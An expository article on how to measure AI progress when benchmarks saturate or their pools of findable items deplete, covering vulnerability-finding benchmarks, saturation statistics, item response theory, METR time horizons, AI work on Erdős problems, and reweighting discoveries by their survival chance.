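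Mozilla could run Opus 4.6, Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber on the source code of Firefox 149, with the same budget and the same rules for accepting a finding. This would be practical because Mozilla describes changing the model in its pipeline as trivial. The main difficulty is that Mozilla has since published many of the fixes, so a newer model might remember some of the flaws from its training data.

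## Benchmarks with a fixed set of items

A fixed benchmark avoids depletion because solving an item does not remove it. A model from 2026 is tested on the same items as a model from 2024, and the order of testing makes no difference.

A fixed set becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly every item, so their scores crowd together just below the maximum. It can also become contaminated, meaning that its published answers end up in the training data of later models. Contamination makes those models look stronger than they are, whereas depletion makes later systems look weaker.

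### Flaws that somebody has already found

Most vulnerability benchmarks use flaws that people have found and fixed. In CyberGym, the model must write an input that triggers one particular known flaw. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) explains that the input must crash the version from before the fix but not the version from after it. This can be checked automatically, but if the developers repaired the flaw only partly, a correct input may crash both versions and be scored as a failure.

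The 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which Team Atlanta won, supplied another fixed set. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested *FuzzingBrain V2*, a system of cooperating language-model agents and fuzzers, on 40 vulnerabilities from the final, all in C or C++ programs. It triggered 36 of them. The researchers classed 12 of the 40 as hard, for example because the flaw lay behind a long chain of function calls. Their system triggered 9 of these, compared with 5 for Team Atlanta's. The comparison favours FuzzingBrain V2 because its developers chose which flaws to call hard and could use models released after the competition, such as GPT-5.2.

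The score also depends on the whole system, not just its models. Without the tools that run the program and show the agents what happened, the total fell from 36 to 28, and the number of hard flaws solved fell from 9 to 1. With those tools, the system leaves only four items for a better one to solve.

One of the hard flaws that FuzzingBrain V2 missed lay behind a similar but shallower bug, and the system stopped searching after it triggered the shallow one. Engineers maintaining live software would fix the shallow bug, and the next searcher could then reach the deeper one, but in a frozen benchmark the shallow bug remains for every model tested.

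### Credit for flaws that are not on the list

Such benchmarks usually measure recall, the share of the listed flaws that a model finds. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Test* that this measure is biased when the full set of flaws is unknown. A model gets no credit for finding a genuine flaw that isn't on the list.

Suppose a program has 10 listed flaws and 40 that nobody knows about. One agent finds 5 of the listed flaws and no others. A second agent finds 2 of the listed flaws and 18 of the others. Recall against the list is 50 per cent for the first agent and 20 per cent for the second, although the second found four times as many flaws. The list also over-represents flaws that were easy for earlier searchers to find, the same bias that affected retests built from Mythos's finds.

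SWE-Test has agents reach branches, the alternative paths a program can take depending on some condition, instead of finding flaws. Shi, Lin and colleagues ran a fuzzer on real programs and hid each input that took a branch no earlier input had taken. They then asked agents to write an input that takes the same branch. The hidden input proves that the task has a solution, and a grader can check an answer just by running the program.

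The benchmark has 60 such tasks from 16 programs. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did best, solving 55 per cent with feedback from a tool on how close each attempt had come and 50 per cent without it. Seven models in the same harness averaged 36 per cent with the feedback and 19 per cent without it. None of the models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so 55 per cent is not the best that 2026 models could do. The harness again made a large difference. With feedback, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 solved 35 per cent of the tasks in one harness and under 4 per cent in another.

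The 60 tasks test only part of finding a flaw, because the agent has to reach a branch but does not have to notice that anything is wrong there. Because a fuzzer reached every target first, the tasks also cannot include places that only a reader of the code would think to look.

In a separate part of SWE-Test, agents have no set target and try to run as much new code as possible. They start with inputs that a fuzzer collected over 72 hours, which already cover the easy branches. This deliberately imitates depletion, but every agent starts from the same depleted state. In 12-hour runs on each of 11 programs, five models found 13 distinct bugs between them. An early version of Qwen3.8-Max found seven, and its predecessor found none.

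This part is scored by the amount of new code covered, which did not reliably predict whether a model found bugs. In the Python interpreter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most coverage and found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max gained a third less and found two.

FuzzingBrain-Bench, from some of the same researchers as FuzzingBrain V2, counts bugs directly but does not require particular ones. It has 77 challenges, each an old version of a program with at least one confirmed flaw. The model can read the source code and submit inputs, and it gets credit for any distinct crash. Two crashes are distinct if they differ in the type of fault or in the names of up to three functions the program was running at the time. To count, a crash must also happen the same way three times in a row.

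Each challenge has a difficulty weight D from 1 to 5, and at most three crashes per challenge count. If a model produces c distinct crashes on a challenge, its total score is

score = Σ min(3, c) × D, summed over the 77 challenges

Sheng, Kezic and colleagues tested three Anthropic models. In the table, the third column shows what the score would be without the weights.

| Model | Challenges with a crash, out of 77 | Crashes, at most 3 per challenge | Weighted score, out of 579 |
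|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 107 | 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 103 | 156 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 54 | 58 |

The numbers of crashes Opus and Sonnet produced differed by only 4 per cent, but weighting widened the gap to 26 per cent. The wider gap may be a fair reward for reaching difficult places, but the weights come from the results of the same three models. A challenge that only one model could crash usually has a weight of 4, so a lucky find by one model makes the challenge look hard. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and plan to use a wider group of models.

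The maximum of 579 is also somewhat artificial. It includes 195 points for the 13 challenges that no model could crash, and it rests on the assumption, which nobody has checked, that every challenge contains three distinct crashes. Giving credit for any crash avoids penalising models for valid but unexpected finds, but the true total remains unknown.

It also makes the score depend more on persistence. Opus often stopped early, using a median of 51 of its 100 permitted turns, while Sonnet typically used all 100. This probably explains why Sonnet did slightly better on the easier challenges, where a model can raise its score by continuing after the first crash. One flaw can also count several times if the program reaches it by different routes, much as grouping by function calls turned ten Windows bugs into twenty.

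### How to tell when a benchmark is saturated

Suppose two models score 96 and 98 per cent on a benchmark of 100 items. If s is a model's score and n the number of items, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error is 2.0 percentage points for the first model's score and 1.4 for the second's. The standard error of the two-point gap between them is 2.4 points, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The benchmark would need about 560 items for a two-point gap to reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

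A fixed set allows a sharper comparison because the tester can look at only the items on which the models differ. Suppose the second model solves everything the first solves, plus two more items. If the models were equally good, one of them would solve both of the differing items half the time. A 6–0 split would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so 300 items would be enough to tell the models apart if the second kept solving two more per 100 and still missed none that the first solved.

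*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation similarly. A benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may lead to distinguishable scores again.

They measure this with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

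R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. On this index, a value of at least 0.7 counts as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 text benchmarks tested reached that level.

That count depends on how the index treats the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number, so 100 items count as 10, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best and fifth-best models scored 98 and 96 per cent on 100 items, the index would be 0.93, or very high. With the full 100 items, it would be 0.50, or moderate. When the researchers used the full number of items across their whole sample, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18 per cent remained in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

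Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Of those released in the previous two years, 43 per cent were already saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, though the difference is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less often saturated, partly because a larger n reduces the standard error in the formula.

Easy items stop being informative first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of items that can still separate models shrinks as models improve. This resembles depletion, except that the easy items stay in the set and every model scores points on them. If 90 of 100 items are easy for all current models, the benchmark in effect compares those models on only the other 10.

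### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in a benchmark lower the score a perfect model would get. If 3 of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97. A model that scores 98 must have matched at least one of the wrong answers, perhaps because it made the same mistake or had seen the key. Near the maximum score, such errors can rank a worse model above a better one.

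Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong labels, ambiguous questions and leaked answers. These 40 were more often saturated than the others. But they were also older, at 52 months on average compared with 31, so people have had longer to find their problems. The study therefore cannot show whether the problems caused the saturation.

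Errors in the items can also make scores level off well below the maximum. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores on such tasks are a poor measure of ability, and a model that has seen the expected solution has an advantage over one that solves the problem in its own way.

### Answers in the training data

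Shi, Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of InterCode-CTF, an older set of hacking exercises, which estimated that a leading model's solutions were leaked about 14 per cent of the time. If a model would solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's items unaided but has memorised the answers to a random 14 per cent, it would score 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.60, or about 66 per cent. It would then rank above a model that solves 64 per cent unaided and has memorised no answers.

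Some benchmark developers use only flaws that became public after a model's training data ends. This stops working when a newer model's training data extends past the dates those flaws became public. FuzzingBrain-Bench blocks network access and removes bug reports and project history from the test environment, but its flaws come from published reports that may be in a model's training data. In SWE-Test, nobody has published the inputs that solve the tasks, so a model has no answers to memorise.

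Keeping a benchmark's items private does not prevent saturation, because a model can reach the maximum score without having trained on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question.

### One scale for models that took different tests

When developers retire a saturated benchmark, new models take a different test from old ones, and their raw scores are no longer comparable. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, addresses this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together. In a common version, the chance that a model solves an item is

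P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the model's chance of solving the item is one half. The discrimination, a, controls how steeply that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 73 per cent of the time when a = 1 and 95 per cent of the time when a = 3.

We can link two benchmarks if the same model has taken both. Suppose a = 1 for every item, all items in an old benchmark have difficulty 0, and all items in a new one are equally difficult.

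| Model | Score on the old benchmark | Score on the new benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | Not taken | 2 |
| Y | 98% | 73% | 4 |
| Z | Not taken | 88% | 5 |

Y's score on the old benchmark puts its ability at about 4. Its score of 73 per cent on the new benchmark puts it one unit above the new items, so their difficulty is 3. Z is two units above the new items, at 5. X and Z have the same raw score and have never taken the same test, but the method places Z three units higher.

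The weak point is Y's score on the old benchmark, which is close to saturation. If Y had solved 97 of 100 items on that benchmark, Z's estimated ability would be about 4.5, and if Y had solved 99, it would be about 5.6. Two items that Z was never tested on can therefore change its estimate by more than one unit.

A tester learns most about a model's ability from items the model has an even chance of solving. With a = 1, an item provides information P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.02 for a 98 per cent chance. An ability estimate from a hundred items therefore has a standard error of 0.2 if the model has an even chance on each item, and 0.7 if it has a 98 per cent chance.

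The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in areas such as coding and mathematics. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch estimates benchmark difficulties and model abilities jointly, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like those assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on a temperature scale. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the index doesn't show what that distance means in practice.

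*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes a price index for AI services that depends on a scale linking different benchmarks. To keep newer benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, the index's developers first fitted it to ten anchor benchmarks, which had to connect older and newer models and still separate the recent ones. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found that the best scores passed 90 per cent at different times, so the set of informative tests, and therefore of possible anchors, kept changing.

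### Where item response theory fails

If a model solves every item, the formula gives no upper limit to its ability, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely. Likewise, if every model fails an item, the item's difficulty could be anywhere above the range of the models' abilities. The 13 challenges in FuzzingBrain-Bench that no model could crash might be just out of reach or practically impossible. A statistician can obtain finite estimates by assuming beforehand that extreme values are unlikely, but those estimates depend more on the assumption than on the results.

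*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an effort to compare models' capabilities using items that every strong model solves. The researchers collected the complete records of successful attempts, including the model's reasoning and use of tools. Another language model compared these records in pairs and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used these judgements to predict how well new models would do on harder items that the judge had not seen.

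The average squared error was about a fifth of that of a weak baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. In cybersecurity, hiding the records of tool use from the judge roughly quadrupled the error. The method also failed at a point where it would have been most useful, when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems in a new way.

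Scoring ability with a single number also assumes a single skill. If every item has a positive a, the model with the higher θ must have the better chance on every item. Fuzzers and code-reading agents break this rule, because each finds flaws that the other almost never would. The fuzzer might score higher on a benchmark full of malformed files and the agent on one full of logic errors, so an overall ability score would mostly reflect the mix of items.

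Separate scales for separate skills can reduce this problem. *Messier* (2026) describes a collection of results from many agent benchmarks. Its developers fitted a version of the formula with the same a for every task. Because many benchmarks mix skills, they classified the individual tasks by subject before comparing their model rankings with Epoch's. The rankings broadly agreed, which supports the order of the models, but the two scales could still disagree about the distances between them.

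### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives its scale a more concrete meaning by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That is the time a person would need, not how long o3 could work, and models usually finish such tasks much faster.

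To measure the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The horizon is the task time t at which the model's chance of success is one half, which occurs when log₂ t = α/β. With α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model succeeds on 73 per cent of 32-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 128-minute tasks.

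The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 software tasks by estimating each task's difficulty both from the models' results alone and from human time. Difficulty for models rose with human time over most of the range, but hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

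The relationship between a task's human time and its difficulty for a model also varies between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. A horizon for software tasks is therefore no guide to other work, and human time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for a model.

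The largest current problem is that METR has few tasks at the top of the scale. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra calls the task set nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

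With so few informative tasks, small decisions in the analysis have a larger effect on the results. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14 per cent. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because the times of those who succeeded understate the task's difficulty. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than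 any single horizon.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

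The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that measurement is becoming more difficult. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so METR has to estimate more of the human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising steadily with human time beyond the 30 hours or so that the earlier tasks covered.

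## Open mathematical problems as a shrinking pool

Anyone can count the open problems on a public list, unlike the undiscovered flaws in Firefox or curl. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed well over a thousand questions in papers and letters, mostly about whole numbers and networks. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which has since become an informal test for AI. Solving a problem shrinks the pool of open ones, much as fixing a flaw reduces the number left in a program.

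### What "open" means on the list

Each problem has its own page with a status and a discussion thread. The site colours solved problems green and open ones red. Its data file has finer labels. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, notes that red also covers "verifiable" problems, which a single example could prove, and "falsifiable" problems, which a single counterexample could disprove.

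Bloom cautions that a problem's open status reflects his current belief. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label as meaning, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution without finding one. It does not mean that anybody has tried to solve the problem.

The figures below come from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) for October 2025, Feng and colleagues for January, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) for August, and the tracking page *Erdős problems in the AI era* for the first and last rows. These sources may differ slightly in which labels they count as open.

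| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

The number of open problems hardly changed in 13 months. The site marked 177 problems as resolved and reversed only six such decisions, but it also added about 176 unresolved problems. Erdős can't pose any more problems, so these additions don't replenish the pool the way new code does. They come from old sources that nobody had catalogued yet, and by the autumn of 2026 they had nearly stopped.

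Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to each problem. One problem can have several entries, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts distinct problems and entries separately.

Many of the early contributions were literature searches. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved. OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers presented GPT-5's results as mathematical breakthroughs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to solved status since that October, mostly by searching the literature. Finding an existing solution shortens the list of open problems but adds no new proof.

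### From 700 problems to four new solutions

Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, wanted a record that included failures. In December 2025 they gave all 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia writes a solution, checks it and revises it, and can report that it found no solution. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed Aletheia's checks.

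| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checks | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5, later 4 |
| Already in the literature | 8, later 9 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The graders spent the most time checking whether solutions had already been published. The count of new solutions had fallen from nine to five by the time the paper appeared in January. By March, when *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) summarised the project, one more had turned out to be already known.

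Aletheia produced new solutions to four of the 700 problems, or about 0.6 per cent. This figure only approximates a success rate, because nobody graded the 488 problems for which Aletheia produced no answer that passed its checks, and some of the 700 did not belong in the pool.

Aletheia found five of the nine old solutions in the literature. It worked out the other four itself, and people later discovered that somebody had already published an answer to each. Those four are rediscoveries, like a second independent report of the same vulnerability. The problems had already left the pool, but the list did not show that they had been solved. Aletheia therefore solved eight problems by its own reasoning, half of which other people had already solved. The team checked the logs for signs of copying, but a model can also reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it.

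Frequent rediscovery suggests that the problems were easy. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors apparently didn't notice that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for selecting China's school olympiad team. Other people independently obtained at least four of the 13 results before Feng and colleagues published them. Feng's team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that none of the new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

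The team also tested Deep Think without Aletheia's harness on the 13 problems. It solved eight, using about twice as much computing per problem. The choice of problems favours Aletheia, just as retesting bugs that Mythos had found favours Mythos.

### Tao's warnings

According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao warns on his wiki that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. If AI solves a problem that has been open for 50 years, it probably stayed open because hardly anyone had tried to solve it.

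Tao also describes a selection effect. An automated system can work through hundreds of obscure problems cheaply, and obscure problems often have simple solutions. The problems that AI solves alone are therefore simple partly because AI attempts so many obscure ones. Tao estimated that only 1 or 2 per cent of the open problems were simple enough for AI to solve alone, which would be 7 to 14 problems in a pool of 700.

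His other main concern is that people rarely report failures. Suppose 100 groups each try 20 problems, with a 1 per cent chance of success on each. The public will hear of about 20 solutions and none of the roughly 1,980 failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that also records failed attempts. The database showed success rates of 1 to 2 per cent.

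Even a complete record of attempts would depend on how people prompted the model. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two of the most active hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier.

### Fewer solutions, but harder problems

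The monthly totals in *Erdős problems in the AI era* show what happened as the year went on.

| Period | Problems marked as resolved |
|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 80 |
| February to May 2026 | 57 |
| June to September 2026 | 34 |

For comparison, Quanta Magazine counts 111 changes from open to solved in the 20 months before September 2025, or about 22 per four months.

The solved problems became much harder, although these totals alone would suggest that AI became less than half as productive within a year. In January, people were celebrating the solution to problem 728, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as open but minor. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist,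 wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. In August, OpenAI's model Astra settled problems 146, 180 and 183 as part of *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

If systems were improving while easy problems ran out, we would see this pattern of falling totals and rising difficulty. But the totals are only rough evidence of depletion, because they include problems that people solved without AI and solutions from old papers, and they depend on when somebody updates the site. For example, OpenAI released proofs for several hundred open problems on 6 October, including many on Bloom's list, but the data file of 17 October had no new solutions for that month. Human effort also changed. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI began to solve them.

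Even a count from a single study can be hard to interpret. In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes concern seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those.

### A list of hard problems chosen in advance

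Bloom had long objected to using his whole list as a benchmark, because the problems vary in difficulty, importance and how much people have already worked on them. In August 2026 he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems for a benchmark run by Epoch AI. He looked for the hardest and most interesting problems, and only included those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Choosing in advance matters because almost any problem can look easy once its solution is known.

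A model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

A gap of two problems could easily be due to chance, but Astra's repeat attempts are more convincing. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while the other models each tried both problems once and solved neither.

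Astra's total rose to five with larger budgets and more attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in all. One of the five was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra disproved his conjecture.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August, so solutions to hard problems became more frequent while the site's monthly totals were falling. The 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's 2, because anyone could make unlimited attempts and the benchmark itself may have drawn more effort to these problems.

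OpenAI's release covered much more than Erdős's problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI published results on 372. Of those 372, the model fully solved 63 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the problems attempted, and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. One proof excludes the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, from a quarter of the strip where they could lie. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver of it.

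These results disprove the broader claim that AI could solve only neglected, easy problems. The sceptical reading of the early counts still stands, since problems 397 and 1089 were no harder to solve just because a later model settled the unit distance conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, but they exclude problems 90 (unit distance), 146 and 183 from that description, because mathematicians had published numerous papers on them.

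A famous problem is not necessarily difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that one may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Astra's solution to problem 74 uses only elementary arguments, although Erdős and two colleagues had suspected the opposite answer.

### Years open and attempts made

The number of people who have seriously tried to solve a problem is a better measure of its difficulty than its age, as with bugs. Suppose a list has 100 easy problems, which a serious attempt solves half the time, and 100 hard ones, which it solves 2 per cent of the time. If nobody tries any of them for 50 years, half of the open problems are still easy. If every problem receives five independent attempts, about 3 easy ones and 90 hard ones remain, so 97 per cent are hard. Real attempts are less informative because mathematicians in the same field tend to try the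 same methods.

Published partial results and earlier papers give at least some record of attempts at a mathematical problem. Software usually has less of a record, since people who read a file and find nothing seldom write about it. The Erdős list also has a known total, and 47 per cent of its problems had been solved by mid-October 2026. But in that percentage, the unit distance conjecture counts the same as a question that a passing remark had already answered. The number of attempts is also unknown unless the searchers disclose it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success before announcing its ten results in August.

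A solution can also make other problems easier. Within weeks of the unit distance result, Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. AFuzz benefited similarly from starting with bugs that others had found in V8.

Testers can pose a solved problem again, unlike a fixed vulnerability. But Feng and colleagues call research problems "single use", because a published solution contaminates later tests. Epoch AI plans to deal with this by dropping problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

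Removing conjectures whose answers could be in a model's training data solves the problem of leaked answers, but it also depletes a fixed benchmark. Once a model's training data extends past October 2026, the comparison will cover at most 51 of the 68 conjectures. Astra's score on those 51 is zero, because all five conjectures it solved are among the 17 removed. A later model that also solved none of the 51 would tie with Astra, even if it could have solved all 17.

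## Measures that adjust for difficulty and earlier searching

When a system searches after others, its count of new finds doesn't show how much it would have found in an untouched pool or how good it is at finding what the others missed. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. In the pool of 60 easy and 40 hard items, a tool that found every easy item and no hard ones would find 60 items if the pool were untouched, compared with 52 for tool A. But it would find none of the 36 hard items that A leaves behind, while a second run of A would find three or four of them.

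### Reweighting finds by their chance of survival

To estimate what a later tool would have found in an untouched pool, an evaluator can give each find a weight. Suppose item *i* had a chance s(i) of surviving all the earlier searches, and the new tool finds it with probability p(i) if it is still there. The expected number of new finds is then the sum of s(i) × p(i) over the original pool. In an untouched pool it would be the sum of p(i) alone, so dividing each find by its survival chance removes the effect of the earlier searches:

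estimated finds in the untouched pool = Σ 1/s(i), for every item *i* that the new tool found

A misses 20 per cent of the easy items and 90 per cent of the hard ones. Each easy item that B finds after A therefore counts as 5, and each hard one as about 1.1. B's expected finds after A are 11.4 easy items and 14.4 hard ones, which gives

11.4/0.2 + 14.4/0.9 = 57 + 16 = 73

This is exactly what B would have found in the untouched pool. Survey statisticians use the same correction, called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, when some people are less likely than others to be sampled. Applying it to discovery counts is a proposal, not established practice.

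The correction needs separate survival chances for easy and hard items. An evaluator who knew only that 48 per cent of all items had survived would calculate 25.8/0.48, or about 54, and conclude that B was hardly better than A. If several tools have searched independently, an item's survival chance is the product of each tool's chance of missing it. After two independent searches by A, an easy item has a survival chance of 0.04 and a hard one 0.81.

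The method fails for items that the earlier tool always finds. If A found all 60 easy items, B would have no easy finds to reweight, and its estimate would be 16 instead of 73. The evaluator could not tell from B's results that B could have found 57 of the easy items. The evaluator can then estimate B's performance only on the kinds of items that A sometimes misses.

Small survival chances also make the estimate unstable. In the original example, the estimate of 73 has a standard error of about 16, nearly all of it from the easy items. If A found 95 per cent of the easy items, only three would remain on average, and each one that B found would count as 20. The standard error would then rise to about 33. Errors in the survival chance can change the estimate substantially. If an evaluator assumed that 10 per cent of the easy items had survived when 20 per cent had, the estimate would be 130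 instead of 73.

### Estimating the survival chances

An evaluator who still has the earlier tool can run it repeatedly on a version of the code that still contains the bugs the new tool found. If the earlier tool finds a bug in 8 of 10 runs, that bug's chance of surviving one search is about 0.2. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of data this requires in *PROBE*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on old versions of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects and looked at bugs that the maintainers later fixed.

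Other models found 87 per cent of the bugs that Luna found in all nine runs, but only 5 per cent of those it never found. Bugs that are easy for one model are thus usually easy for the others, so Luna would already have found most of the bugs that a later model was best at finding. Reweighting also works worst for these bugs. If Luna found a bug in nine out of nine runs, the bug's estimated chance of surviving Luna's search is zero. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 11, but the true chance could easily be 1 in 100.

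Comparing old and new versions of the same program provides another estimate. Kim and colleagues tested models on a Windows build from December 2025, then replayed the attacks on the September 2026 build, which included nine months of Microsoft's fixes. The table shows how many attacks still worked, and the last column gives the weight each kind of find would receive.

| What the flaw allows | Found in the old build | Still worked in the new build | Share surviving | Weight |
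|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code | 38 | 6 | 16% | 6.3 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 26 | 4 | 15% | 6.5 |
| Reading protected memory | 114 | 50 | 44% | 2.3 |
| Only crashing the system | 70 | 50 | 71% | 1.4 |

If a new system searched only the September build and found 3 flaws of the first kind and 20 of the last, these weights would turn its 23 finds into about 47 for the December build. The correction works whatever the reason a flaw survived, whether nobody had found it or Microsoft knew about it and had more urgent things to fix.

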